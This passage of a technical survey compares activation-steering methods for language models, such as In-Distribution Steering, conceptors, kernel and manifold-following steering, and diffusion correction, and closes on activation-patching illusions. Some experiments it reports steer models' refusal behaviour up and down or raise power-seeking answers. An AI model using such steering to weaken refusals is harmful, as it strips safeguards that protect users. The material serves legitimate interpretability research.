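Mean matching minimises movement, but it may still harm the model or change its behaviour too little. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves in a theoretical setting that even weak steering raises the model's average prediction error on its training data. Steering past the target can also be useful. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B away from toxic text at one layer. At α = 3, the average toxicity score fell from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite, while median perplexity rose by 33% and 36%. Steering by more than one class difference is probably needed partly because most words in a toxic comment are harmless, so averaging over all of them dilutes the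 difference.

### A separate strength for each token

Even when a set of steered activations has the right mean, individual activations can lie far outside the target class. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, therefore set α separately for each token and layer:

1. They record activations at the last token of prompts where the model shows a behaviour and of prompts where it doesn't. The steering vector v is the usual difference of means.
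2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these activations vary most. The method keeps enough of them to account for 40% of the variance, because distances and densities are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.
3. Within this smaller space, they compute each target activation's Mahalanobis distance from the target mean. The 95th percentile of these distances becomes the threshold.
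4. For every token, the method chooses the largest α that keeps h + αv within the threshold. If no α does, it chooses the one that brings the activation closest to the target mean.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of α, so the quadratic formula gives α directly. The method steers only at layers where v separates the two kinds of prompt well.

In the two-dimensional example, a Gaussian target class has a threshold of about 2.45. The activation (3, 10) gets α = 1.97, which takes it to the far edge of the target region. The activation (3, 14) is already two standard deviations from the target mean in the second coordinate, so it can't be steered as far within the region and gets α = 1.46. No steering strength brings (3, 16) into the region, and the method uses α = 0.75. The method therefore steers as strongly as the threshold allows, rather than toward the middle of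 the target class.

Vogels and colleagues compared their method with fixed-strength addition and with MERA, another adaptive method, on six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects. If steering makes things worse, the score is negative and gives the share of good answers lost. The table shows averages over the six models for seven multiple-choice datasets and three tests with open-ended answers. Perplexity is measured on the open-ended answers.

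| Method | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| Addition, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Addition, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering changed behaviour far more than addition did, with slightly higher perplexity, but it also applied more steering overall. In Gemma 2 2B, its coefficient averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over all layers and tokens, depending on the test. Addition with α = 1 averaged 0.08, so it was applied to only about one in twelve combinations of layer and token. Some of the advantage may therefore come from steering at more layers rather than from the threshold.

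Addition did much better on the open-ended refusal test. At α = 1 it scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for In-Distribution Steering, and had lower perplexity (5.1 versus 5.8). Raising α to 1.5 cut its score to 0.66. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. This fits the idea that problems start when the shift exceeds one class difference, although the multiple-choice scores improved slightly over the same range.

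The amount of steering doesn't fully explain the increase in perplexity. On the refusal test in Gemma 2 2B, MERA had an average coefficient of 0.28 and a perplexity of 18.1. In-Distribution Steering had a higher average coefficient, 0.33, on a test about preferring immediate rewards, but its perplexity was 4.0. How strongly an activation can be steered before perplexity rises sharply evidently depends on the behaviour and the input, which is a good reason to adapt the strength.

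It is less clear that the 95th percentile marks a meaningful boundary. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a looser threshold made steering slightly more effective. The method also measures distance only along the directions that PCA keeps, so any part of v outside them can push the activation arbitrarily far undetected. Vogels and colleagues point out that rotation methods do not guarantee that activations stay in distribution, but their own method guarantees this only along the PCA directions.

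### Clamping and conceptors

MERA adds just enough of v to raise an activation's component along v to a fixed level. Clamping similarly sets one feature of a sparse autoencoder to a chosen value at every token, regardless of its original value. Like rotation to a common target angle, clamping erases natural variation between tokens.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared clamping with addition for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Across both models, the harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.165 with addition and 0.088 with clamping. The gap was smaller in the 9B model alone, where addition averaged 0.166 and clamping 0.123. Both methods scored low, below adding a difference of class means (0.239) and far below asking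 for the concept in the prompt (0.894).

The gap is surprisingly large, because sparse autoencoder features are zero at most tokens, where clamping and addition should do the same thing. The published clamping formula may explain this, because it subtracts the feature's value before the threshold that sets small values to zero. If the code did the same, clamping also changed activations at tokens where the feature was inactive, by amounts that had little to do with the concept. That could also explain why Wu and colleagues found that very small clamping values affected the text about as much as large ones.

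Conceptors use the shape of the target activations without adding a vector at all. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiply the activation by a matrix that shrinks it most in directions where target activations are small:

h′ = βCh, where C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹ and R = XᵀX / n

X holds n recorded target activations as rows, a sets how selective the matrix is, and β rescales the result. Postmus and Abreu found that a = 0.1 worked best. At this setting, a component keeps 90% of its length if its mean square in the target activations is 900, but only 1% if it is 1. R measures size around zero rather than spread around the mean, so the ellipsoid is centred on the zero vector, like the sphere in norm-preserving methods.

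GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, named countries' capitals with 82% accuracy when steered with conceptors and 32% when steered by addition. For antonyms, the figures were 52% and 21%. The additive baseline was weak, however, because it added the average activation from prompts that demonstrate the task, not a difference between two means. Subtracting a general average first, which is closer to what the theory recommends, raised addition to 64% for capitals and 31% for antonyms. Conceptors were still much more accurate, but these tasks need only very short answers. A matrix that removes everything the task doesn't use could do well on them and still ruin ordinary text, a possibility Postmus and Abreu leave to later work.

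### Which examples should define the means?

How well matching the target mean works is limited by the examples used to estimate that mean. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose taking these examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. They computed refusal directions from seven datasets, three of which had been used to train the model Tülu 3 8B. They measured steerability, the share of prompts for which at least one steering strength produces the intended change, averaged over increasing and decreasing refusal.

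Steerability in Tülu averaged 0.96 with the three datasets it was trained on and 0.89 with the four external ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven, showed the same pattern with a slightly larger gap, 0.91 to 0.82. The three datasets seem to contain better examples of refusal for both models, so familiarity with the data probably isn't the main reason they work better. The choice of examples can still matter more than the choice of steering function. Among the external datasets, steerability in Tülu ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

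Bodin and colleagues also prove that a difference of means can be the shortest route from one class to the other. They assume that activations form an elliptical cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes divides it into the two classes. A real boundary could easily lie at another angle. The difference of means would then no longer be the shortest route in ordinary distance, but for an elliptical cloud it would still be the shortest in Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is arguably more relevant to staying close to natural activations.

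### Clusters and curves

A mean and a covariance fully describe a Gaussian distribution, but they can badly misrepresent other distributions. Suppose half of the activations with a concept lie at (5, 3) and half at (5, −3). Activations without the concept have mean (0, 0) and vary only in the second coordinate, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Mean matching centers these activations on (5, 0), in the empty space between the clusters, and only about 5% end up within one unit of either cluster. Also matching the covariance triples their spread and raises the share to 32%. If the two clusters were at (0, 3) and (0, −3) instead, the class means would be equal and additive steering would have no vector to add.

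Covariance matching does worse when the target activations are spread evenly around a circle. If the original activations are Gaussian, it produces a round cloud with exactly the right mean and covariance, so the cloud's Fréchet distance from the natural activations is zero. But only 15% of the steered activations come within 10% of the circle's radius, and 22% are less than halfway from the centre to the circle.

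In-Distribution Steering would do better on a perfect two-dimensional circle, partly by luck. Every point on the circle has the same Mahalanobis distance, so the threshold region is the circle and everything inside it. The largest permitted α moves an activation to the edge of this region, where the natural activations are. But the activation would land wherever its straight path meets the circle, which for the weekdays could be at the wrong day.

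#### Steering that depends on nearby examples

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by sorting activations into clusters. Its method, CHaRS, uses optimal transport to match clusters that lack the concept to clusters that have it, which gives each cluster that lacks the concept its own shift. An activation then moves by a mixture of these shifts, with more weight on the shifts of nearby clusters.

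Makarov proves that this flexibility has a limit. If pᵢ is the share of original activations in cluster i and Dᵢ is that cluster's shift, then

Σ pᵢDᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋

however the method pairs the clusters. The pairing only divides the same average shift among them. With the settings in the published code, CHaRS gives nearby clusters so little extra weight that every activation moves by almost the plain difference of means. In eight tests covering toxicity and perplexity, Makarov found it statistically equivalent to adding the difference of means at every layer.

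A version with 32 clusters and much more weight on the nearest ones did differ from addition. At a strength of one class difference, it left 4% less toxicity than addition in Gemma and 6% less in Granite, but neither result was significant. At three class differences, it left 39% and 61% less. It was also more fluent than addition at the same toxicity, with 7% and 12.5% lower perplexity. However, a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters left about 30% less toxicity than addition in both models. Much of the gain may therefore come from a better overall direction rather than from shifting each activation differently.

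*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) steers without clustering the recorded activations. Each recorded activation with the concept attracts the activation being steered, and each one without it repels it. With the Gaussian kernel, the default measure of similarity, distant examples have almost no influence, so an activation between two target clusters moves towards the nearer one. With the simplest kernel, the dot product, the method reduces to adding the difference of means.

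The tests covered six behaviours, such as sycophancy, with 50 questions for each. The results depended on the model. In Mistral 7B, the average probability of the target answer was 66% with both addition and CHaRS, and 81% with the kernel method. General ability fell from 69.7% without steering to 58.8% with addition, 58.2% with CHaRS and 62.3% with the kernel method. In Gemma 2 9B, the average probability of the target answer was between 80% and 85% with all three methods, and the kernel method reduced general ability slightly more than the other two.

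The kernel method's lead in Mistral is probably too large to be due to chance, which suggests that local structure can matter even for fairly simple behaviours. But toxicity and these six behaviours each have only two poles, and none of the comparisons involved a concept like the day of the week, where a Gaussian description fails most clearly.

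## Does steering along the manifold give more natural behaviour?

In several experiments, outputs were more natural when researchers steered along a curve fitted to a model's activations, or moved steered activations back towards natural ones, than when they only added a vector. The results are clearest for concepts whose values have a known order, such as weekdays. But the methods often replaced different amounts of the activation, and the curve's advantage disappeared in a comparison where they replaced the same amount.

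### Two fitted curves

Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of question: which day of the week comes a given number of days after another, the same for months, which letter comes two places after another in the alphabet, and how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice. They drew a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer. The curves for days and months close into loops, while those for letters and ages have two ends.

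They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all possible answers, with one extra entry for every other token. On the weekday questions, the model puts most of its probability on one day and divides much of the rest between that day's neighbours. Its average outputs therefore form a loop too. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, so that ordinary distance matches the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

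d(p, q) = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

However, much of the agreement for letters and ages is automatic. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the answers, and the distance along any curve through 91 points grows roughly with the number of points it passes. Two curves through the ages in the same scrambled order would probably agree almost as well, so the steering experiments are better evidence.

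### Straight and curved paths

To steer, Wurgaft and colleagues picked two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and moved the activation from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps. They did this once in a straight line and once along the curve, and recorded the model's output at each step. They repeated this for up to 50 pairs of answers per task, using 16 prompts.

Along the curve, probability shifted steadily from each answer to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between distant answers without passing through the ones in between, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the unrelated tokens had a higher combined probability than any single answer.

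A path's score is the sum of the Bhattacharyya distances, −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), between each of its 50 outputs p and the nearest point q on the output curve. The last two columns below convert the average distance into the share of a natural output's probability that would have to move to tokens it never predicts to produce the same distance.

| Task | Total, curved path | Total, straight path | Misplaced probability, curved | Misplaced probability, straight |
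|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 9% | 24% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 19% | 42% |

On average, the deviation was 2.8 times lower along the curve. For weekdays, though, even the straight path stayed fairly close to natural outputs. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that is certain of Monday, so the total of 0.93 over 50 steps is equivalent to fewer than three deviations of that size. The straight path apparently gives nearly natural outputs most of the way and changes abruptly in between, much like the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. For ages, the total is equivalent to 39 deviations of that size, and even the curved path strays far from the fitted outputs.

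Both paths lead to the same answer. Someone who only wants the model to say Friday can insert Friday's average activation directly. The path matters to someone who wants an intermediate result, or who wants a small change in steering strength to have a small effect. These results are therefore at least as relevant to predictability as to naturalness.

The score also depends on a curve fitted to the same model's outputs. The spline filled in the outputs between Monday's average and Tuesday's, and perhaps no ordinary prompt produces them. A gradual transition from Monday to Tuesday therefore counts as natural partly because of how the curve was built. The activation curve has the same weakness, given the gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between the weekdays.

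### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced points on the output curve between two answers and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began with a straight line between the two average activations and did not use the activation curve. It adjusted ten control points in a 32-dimensional space until the outputs matched their targets as closely as possible. The paper calls the resulting path a pullback.

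The table shows how closely these paths followed the activation curve, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | R², path optimised for natural outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The outputs alone were enough to recover much of the activation curve, though less of it for ages. This is the study's best evidence that the curve helps produce the model's answers. However, the R² covers only the directions that contain 99% of the curve's variance, so a path could score well and still drift in other directions.

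For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on activations whose norm departed from a steady transition between the norms at the two ends. Wurgaft and colleagues added the penalty to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". Evidently, activations with unnatural norms could also reduce the mismatch with the target outputs, so natural outputs don't guarantee natural activations. The penalty helped to rule out some unnatural solutions, but unlike a norm-preserving method, it let the norm change gradually from one end to the other.

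The penalty may also account for part of the result. The search measured norms in PCA coordinates, which usually have the average activation as their origin. If so, the penalty discouraged changes in distance from the centre of the loop, which alone would bend the month path into an arc. The weekday search had no penalty and still reached 0.77.

The approach also worked on two-dimensional shapes. In one task, each word in the prompt stands for a position on a 5 × 5 grid, and the text is a random walk between neighbouring positions. Steering along one axis of a fitted surface moved the model's prediction along that axis and hardly changed it along the other. Straight-line steering made the prediction jump between positions.

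Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model of a car on a hill. With curved steering, the car moved smoothly through the predicted frames, while straight steering blurred it or left its position ambiguous. The numerical scores are less informative because the researchers define behaviour by the activation's distance from points on the activation curve, which guarantees some agreement between activations and behaviour.

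### How much does the curve contribute?

The straight and curved paths in the language experiments differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in shape. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation that lies in 64 PCA dimensions and kept the rest of what the model had computed for the prompt. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which removed everything specific to the prompt. This also tends to lower the norm, because an average of differing vectors is shorter than the vectors typically are. Either effect could account for some of the unnatural outputs.

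In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) restricted both paths to the same 64 dimensions. They used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average deviation from natural outputs along each path and the result for their own method.

| Method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
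| Fitted curve, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Label-free method, all 4,096 dimensions | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

When both methods had equal access to the activation, steering along the curve gave outputs no more natural than steering along the straight line, except for a slight advantage on letters. Both methods often failed to steer. On weekdays, only 29% of paths ended with the target day as the model's top prediction. But the curve also had no advantage on months and ages, where every path ended with the target as the top prediction. The curve passed through 82% of the months and 95% of the ages in between, so a path can visit answers in the right order without producing more natural outputs by this measure.

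#### Learning the geometry without labels

The label-free method builds on an idea from Wurgaft and colleagues, who describe each path as the shortest route under some way of measuring length. With ordinary length, the shortest route is a straight line. If steps count as longer where natural activations are rare, the shortest route follows the activation curve. If a step's length is how much it changes the output, the shortest route is the kind of path sought in the reverse test.

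Oozeer and colleagues approximate this last kind of length. They train an encoder, a small network that maps activations to new coordinates, so that the distance between two encodings matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. They then search for the shortest path in those coordinates. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not the correct answer to each prompt or the order of the answers.

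Compared with the better of the two baselines, this path was 12 times closer to natural outputs on weekdays and 2.4 times closer on months. It was 1.5 times farther on letters and 2.8 times farther on ages. It steered more strongly on every task. On ages, it ended with a 78% probability on the target, compared with 14% for the baselines.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because this method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation while the baselines replace a 64-dimensional part. They also trained versions of the encoder within the 64 dimensions, and none of the 22 they tested on weekdays and months did better than steering along the straight line.

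The curvature of the path may have contributed very little. As a check on the weekdays task, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the encoder with exact calculations through the model's last layers. The new paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and all the reported scores were the same. This could mean that the encoder is very accurate, or that both searches began with a straight line and hardly moved from it. In the second case, a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would work just as well. On the ages task, the path passed through only 14% of the answers in between, which resembles the jumps of a straight path. Oozeer and colleagues list the full-dimensional straight line as one of the most direct controls to run next.

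#### What a rotation would do

Neither study tested a norm-preserving rotation. The offset circle discussed earlier suggests that the shortest rotation from one average activation to another would miss the curve, as the straight line between them does, because both pass through the same directions.

The next block would therefore receive the same inputs as on the straight path. Both studies steered at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, so the norm can affect only a few later additions. A rotation should therefore produce nearly the same jumps between answers. It would space its 50 steps differently along the route, which could change the total score a little.

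### Less familiar curves

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept with continuous values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied between 300 and 700, the activations lay along a curve.

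They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Along the straight path, the predicted distribution became much wider partway. Along a fitted spline, the mean moved while the standard deviation stayed near 100. The paper shows this in plots and gives no overall score. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two end distributions would have a standard deviation of 224.

A wide prediction can be natural for this model. When a list switched abruptly from numbers around 300 to numbers around 700, the model's own predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. It also predicts a wide spread around 500 when the list warrants one. Steering along the straight path is imprecise, because it changes the spread when the experimenter wanted to change only the mean. But we can't tell from the outputs whether the activations along that path are far from natural ones.

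Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with a series of linear probes, each trained to detect one value of the mean. Interpolating between the probes kept the spread steady only for means between 300 and about 500. They could not predict the activations for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the movements along two separate curves, so an experimenter who wants to control both would need to map the whole surface.

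#### Curveball Steering

For behaviours such as power-seeking or humour, nobody knows the right curve in advance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates one with polynomial kernel PCA, which describes an activation by its entries and their products. A straight step in these coordinates becomes a curved one in the original space. The method takes the step, maps the result approximately back to the original space and restores the part of the activation that the coordinates didn't capture. The baseline adds the difference between class means, after scaling that difference to length one.

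On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, Curveball shifted the answers further than addition did in seven of eight comparisons across Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 Mini. For example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama by 47 points, against 16 for addition. On open-ended answers, Curveball did better than addition in three comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. In Llama, it raised the rudeness score by 26 points, against 86 for addition, and the humour score by 28, against 55.

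Addition may have been too weak in some of these tests. In Phi, it never shifted the multiple-choice answers by more than 2.9 points, while Curveball shifted them by up to 93. The steering coefficient measures distance in the original space for addition but in the kernel coordinates for Curveball, so equal coefficients don't mean equally strong steering. The scores also measure how much behaviour changed, not how natural it was.

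Raval and colleagues argue that activation spaces are curved, since distances along a learned surface often differ from straight-line distances. But they measure the straight-line distances in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates, whose units are arbitrary. If the decoder doubled every length, distances along a flat surface would be twice the straight-line distances. A valid test would use straight-line distances between the activations themselves.

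Their experiment with artificial data is more informative because they set the curvature themselves. When the data lay on a nearly flat surface, Curveball and addition performed similarly. On strongly curved surfaces, Curveball stayed about three times closer to the data than addition did. If a concept such as sentiment is nearly flat within the normal range of activations, following the curve offers little advantage over addition.

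### Moving steered activations back

A generative model can learn what natural activations look like without a known curve or any labels. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a model on a billion activations from web text. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. They use it to correct an activation after ordinary additive steering:

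1. They add the concept vector as usual and standardise the result, so that each entry has the same average and spread across natural activations.
2. They mix the result with random noise ε. With t = 0.5, the mixture (1 − t)h + tε contains equal parts of each.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps.
4. They undo the standardisation and let the language model continue.

The noise hides fine details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of natural activations. A strong concept should survive because it is too large for the noise to hide. More noise allows a larger correction but also erases more information about the text.

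Luo and colleagues tested the method on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, on three personality traits and on sentiment. In all three tests, the method gave better fluency at the same concept strength, according to judge models or automatic measures. For positive sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, a corrected vector 1.6 times as long as a typical activation gave the same fluency as an uncorrected one 1.2 times as long. When asked to continue "as a young child", the uncorrected model kept repeating that it had been a very good student, while the corrected one began a story about a girl born with a disability. Fluency here was measured by the probability the model assigned to its own text. Models often assign high probability to repetition, so the measure may understate the improvement.

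The gains were largest when the added vector was longer than the average activation. At equal lengths, adding a vector perpendicular to the activation already gives a concept score of 0.71, a level at which Aparin and Gaintseva found severe damage. In the test of an "evil" persona, the examples with and without the correction both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The method therefore helps most when steering is already strong enough to harm the text, and less when steering is moderate.

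Better diffusion models also led to better steering. In a series of models trained on activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, steering scores rose steadily with training compute. This supports the idea that moving closer to natural activations helps. However, a better diffusion model probably also preserves more information about the text, which would separately improve fluency.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with plain addition, not with a norm-preserving method. Denoising with the diffusion model probably returns unusually long activations to a normal length, so part of the gain could come from the change in norm. Rescaling the steered activation without the diffusion model would test this. Aparin and Gaintseva found that a fixed norm makes strong steering more harmful, so most of the benefit probably comes from changing the direction.

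#### How natural are the corrected activations?

The generated activations still differ measurably from real ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Luo and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 5.93 between generated and real activations. The floor, measured between two samples of real activations, is 2.60, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions are 6.91 from the originals. For the smaller Llama, the best generative model reached 0.53, compared with a floor of 0.22.

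These figures say little about curved structure, since even a round Gaussian cloud can match a circle perfectly by this measure, as noted earlier.

A more useful test adds noise to natural activations, removes it with the diffusion model and passes the result back to the language model. This raised prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder, so the correction evidently keeps most of what the language model needs from an ordinary activation. But the diffusion model handles each token separately and has no access to the text, so it could turn a steered activation into one that is natural for a different sentence.

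### Does quality fall with distance from the manifold?

The case for these methods assumes that a model's output gets worse as an activation moves away from the manifold. Xu and colleagues turned this assumption into a formula, the validity-decay model. They give each activation a validity between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from the manifold. After the experimenter adds m times a steering vector Δh, they assume that the average validity is

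D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L controls how slowly validity falls, and p controls the shape of the decline. All three have separate values for positive and negative strengths. The log-odds of a coherent answer are aD(m) + b, and the log-odds of preferring the target concept are (a + km)D(m) + b, where a and b differ between the two formulas.

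Both formulas fit the measurements well, usually with an R² above 0.95. But Xu and colleagues fitted them to the steering strength and never measured an activation's distance from the manifold. The formulas have so many adjustable constants that they could fit many smooth curves, whatever caused the decline.

Normalisation alone can produce the same formulas. Suppose the rest of the model did nothing but normalise the steered activation and measure its component along some direction w. If h and Δh are perpendicular, adding mΔh multiplies the norm by √(1 + m²/L), where L = ‖h‖²/‖Δh‖². Apart from a constant factor, the measured component is

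(w·h + m w·Δh)(1 + m²/L)^(−½)

This is the formula for preference with m₀ = 0 and p = ½. Preference rises almost linearly at first and then levels off, as Xu and colleagues observed. If w is perpendicular to Δh, the term with m in the first bracket disappears, which leaves the formula for coherence. Coherence declines because the added vector makes up a growing share of the normalised activation, which shrinks the rest.

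Distance from the manifold may still matter, because later layers compute much more than a single measurement. A good fit to these curves can't separate the effect of distance from that of dilution. An experimenter could separate them by comparing steered activations that have the same norm and concept score but differ in how unusual they are. The diffusion model's error could measure that difference, since Luo and colleagues suggest that it may show how atypical an activation is. If coherence still fell as the error rose, dilution could not be the whole explanation.

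## Can patching mislead even when the norm looks normal?

Patching can produce the intended answer through a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary inputs, even when the activation's norm looks normal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for patches that replace only an activation's component along one direction. Such a patch combines parts of two activations into a vector that the model may never produce by itself.

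If v is a direction of length one, patching from activation a into activation h gives

h′ = h + (v·a − v·h) v

The result has a's component along v and keeps everything else from h. In effect this is additive steering with a coefficient that depends on both inputs. It can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and later parts of the model respond to changes along v. When a patch succeeds, experimenters usually conclude that the model keeps the relevant information along v. But v can meet the two conditions by combining two unrelated directions:

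- A disconnected direction has different values for the two inputs, but nothing later in the model reads it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but it has nearly the same value for every ordinary input.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does almost nothing, but patching along a mixture of the two can change the output. This is because the difference along the disconnected direction then also moves the activation along the dormant one.

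### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It multiplies a number x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is always (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·0 + x = x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although its output weight is 2. The third carries the input to the output.

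Patching the third unit from input −1 into input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, −1) and the output from 1 to −1, as it should. Now suppose the experimenter patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which doesn't involve the third unit at all. The two hidden states have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, so

h′ = (1, 0, 1) − √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (0, −1, 1)

The output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, the same as with the correct patch. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

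The norm is √2 before and after the patch. The patch only flips the sign of the component along v, so it is a Householder reflection like the one Pham and Nguyen use for steering. But no input produces the patched activation (0, −1, 1), because the second unit is zero for every input.

The norm does change if the two inputs differ in size. Patching from 5 into 1 gives (3, 2, 1), which has a norm of 3.74 instead of 1.41. But an input of 2.65 would naturally produce a state with the same norm. Every norm is natural for some input to this network, so checking the norm alone cannot reveal the patch.

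Measuring the distance to natural states doesn't help either. Those states lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). The misleading patch ends 1.22 units from that line, while the correct patch, (1, 0, −1), ends 1.41 units from it. The correct patch is further off the manifold because it leaves the first unit at a value that no longer matches the third, but the output doesn't depend on the first unit.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

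To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the name of the person who receives it. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seems to contribute little.

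Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the name-order signal. DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the intended change in output. They ran it once on the residual stream after layer 8 and once inside that layer's MLP block. The block expands its input to 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore don't affect the block's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the directions orthogonal to them form its row space.

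To test for the illusion, the experimenter splits the direction into its null-space part, which is certainly disconnected, and its row-space part, then patches along the row-space part alone. If the effect remains, it did not depend on the disconnected part. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch relied on differences that don't affect the model's output.

The table shows results on sentences whose names, objects, places and template were not used in the search. The middle column gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference between the two names.

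| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's whole hidden layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but replacing a single direction in that layer removed nearly half of its preference for that name. Most of this effect depended on the direction's null-space part, which doesn't affect the MLP's output. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, these figures imply that about five sixths of the difference between the prompts along this direction came from the null-space part.

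The nearly equal lengths also fit the theory. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the dormant direction by the original difference times cos α sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. (The output weight of 2 in the three-unit network makes up for that half.)

A related check patches both parts at once, each with its own value from the other prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching*, a 2023 blog post in which the same researchers first described the problem, reports that this removes the effect. The effect appears only when a single number sets both parts. In the three-unit network, copying the first and second units separately from the run on input −1 into the run on input 1 changes the state to (−1, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

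The direction in the residual stream passed the test. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later attention heads are most sensitive, while two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. This is reassuring for steering, which usually acts on the residual stream.

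But the test is less strict there. Later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if three particular attention heads did not read it. Patching the direction also had a somewhat larger effect than replacing the whole residual-stream vector with one from the other prompt. A perfectly faithful patch should probably not have a larger effect than the natural activation it imitates, so part of the patch's effect may still be artificial.

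#### Changing facts

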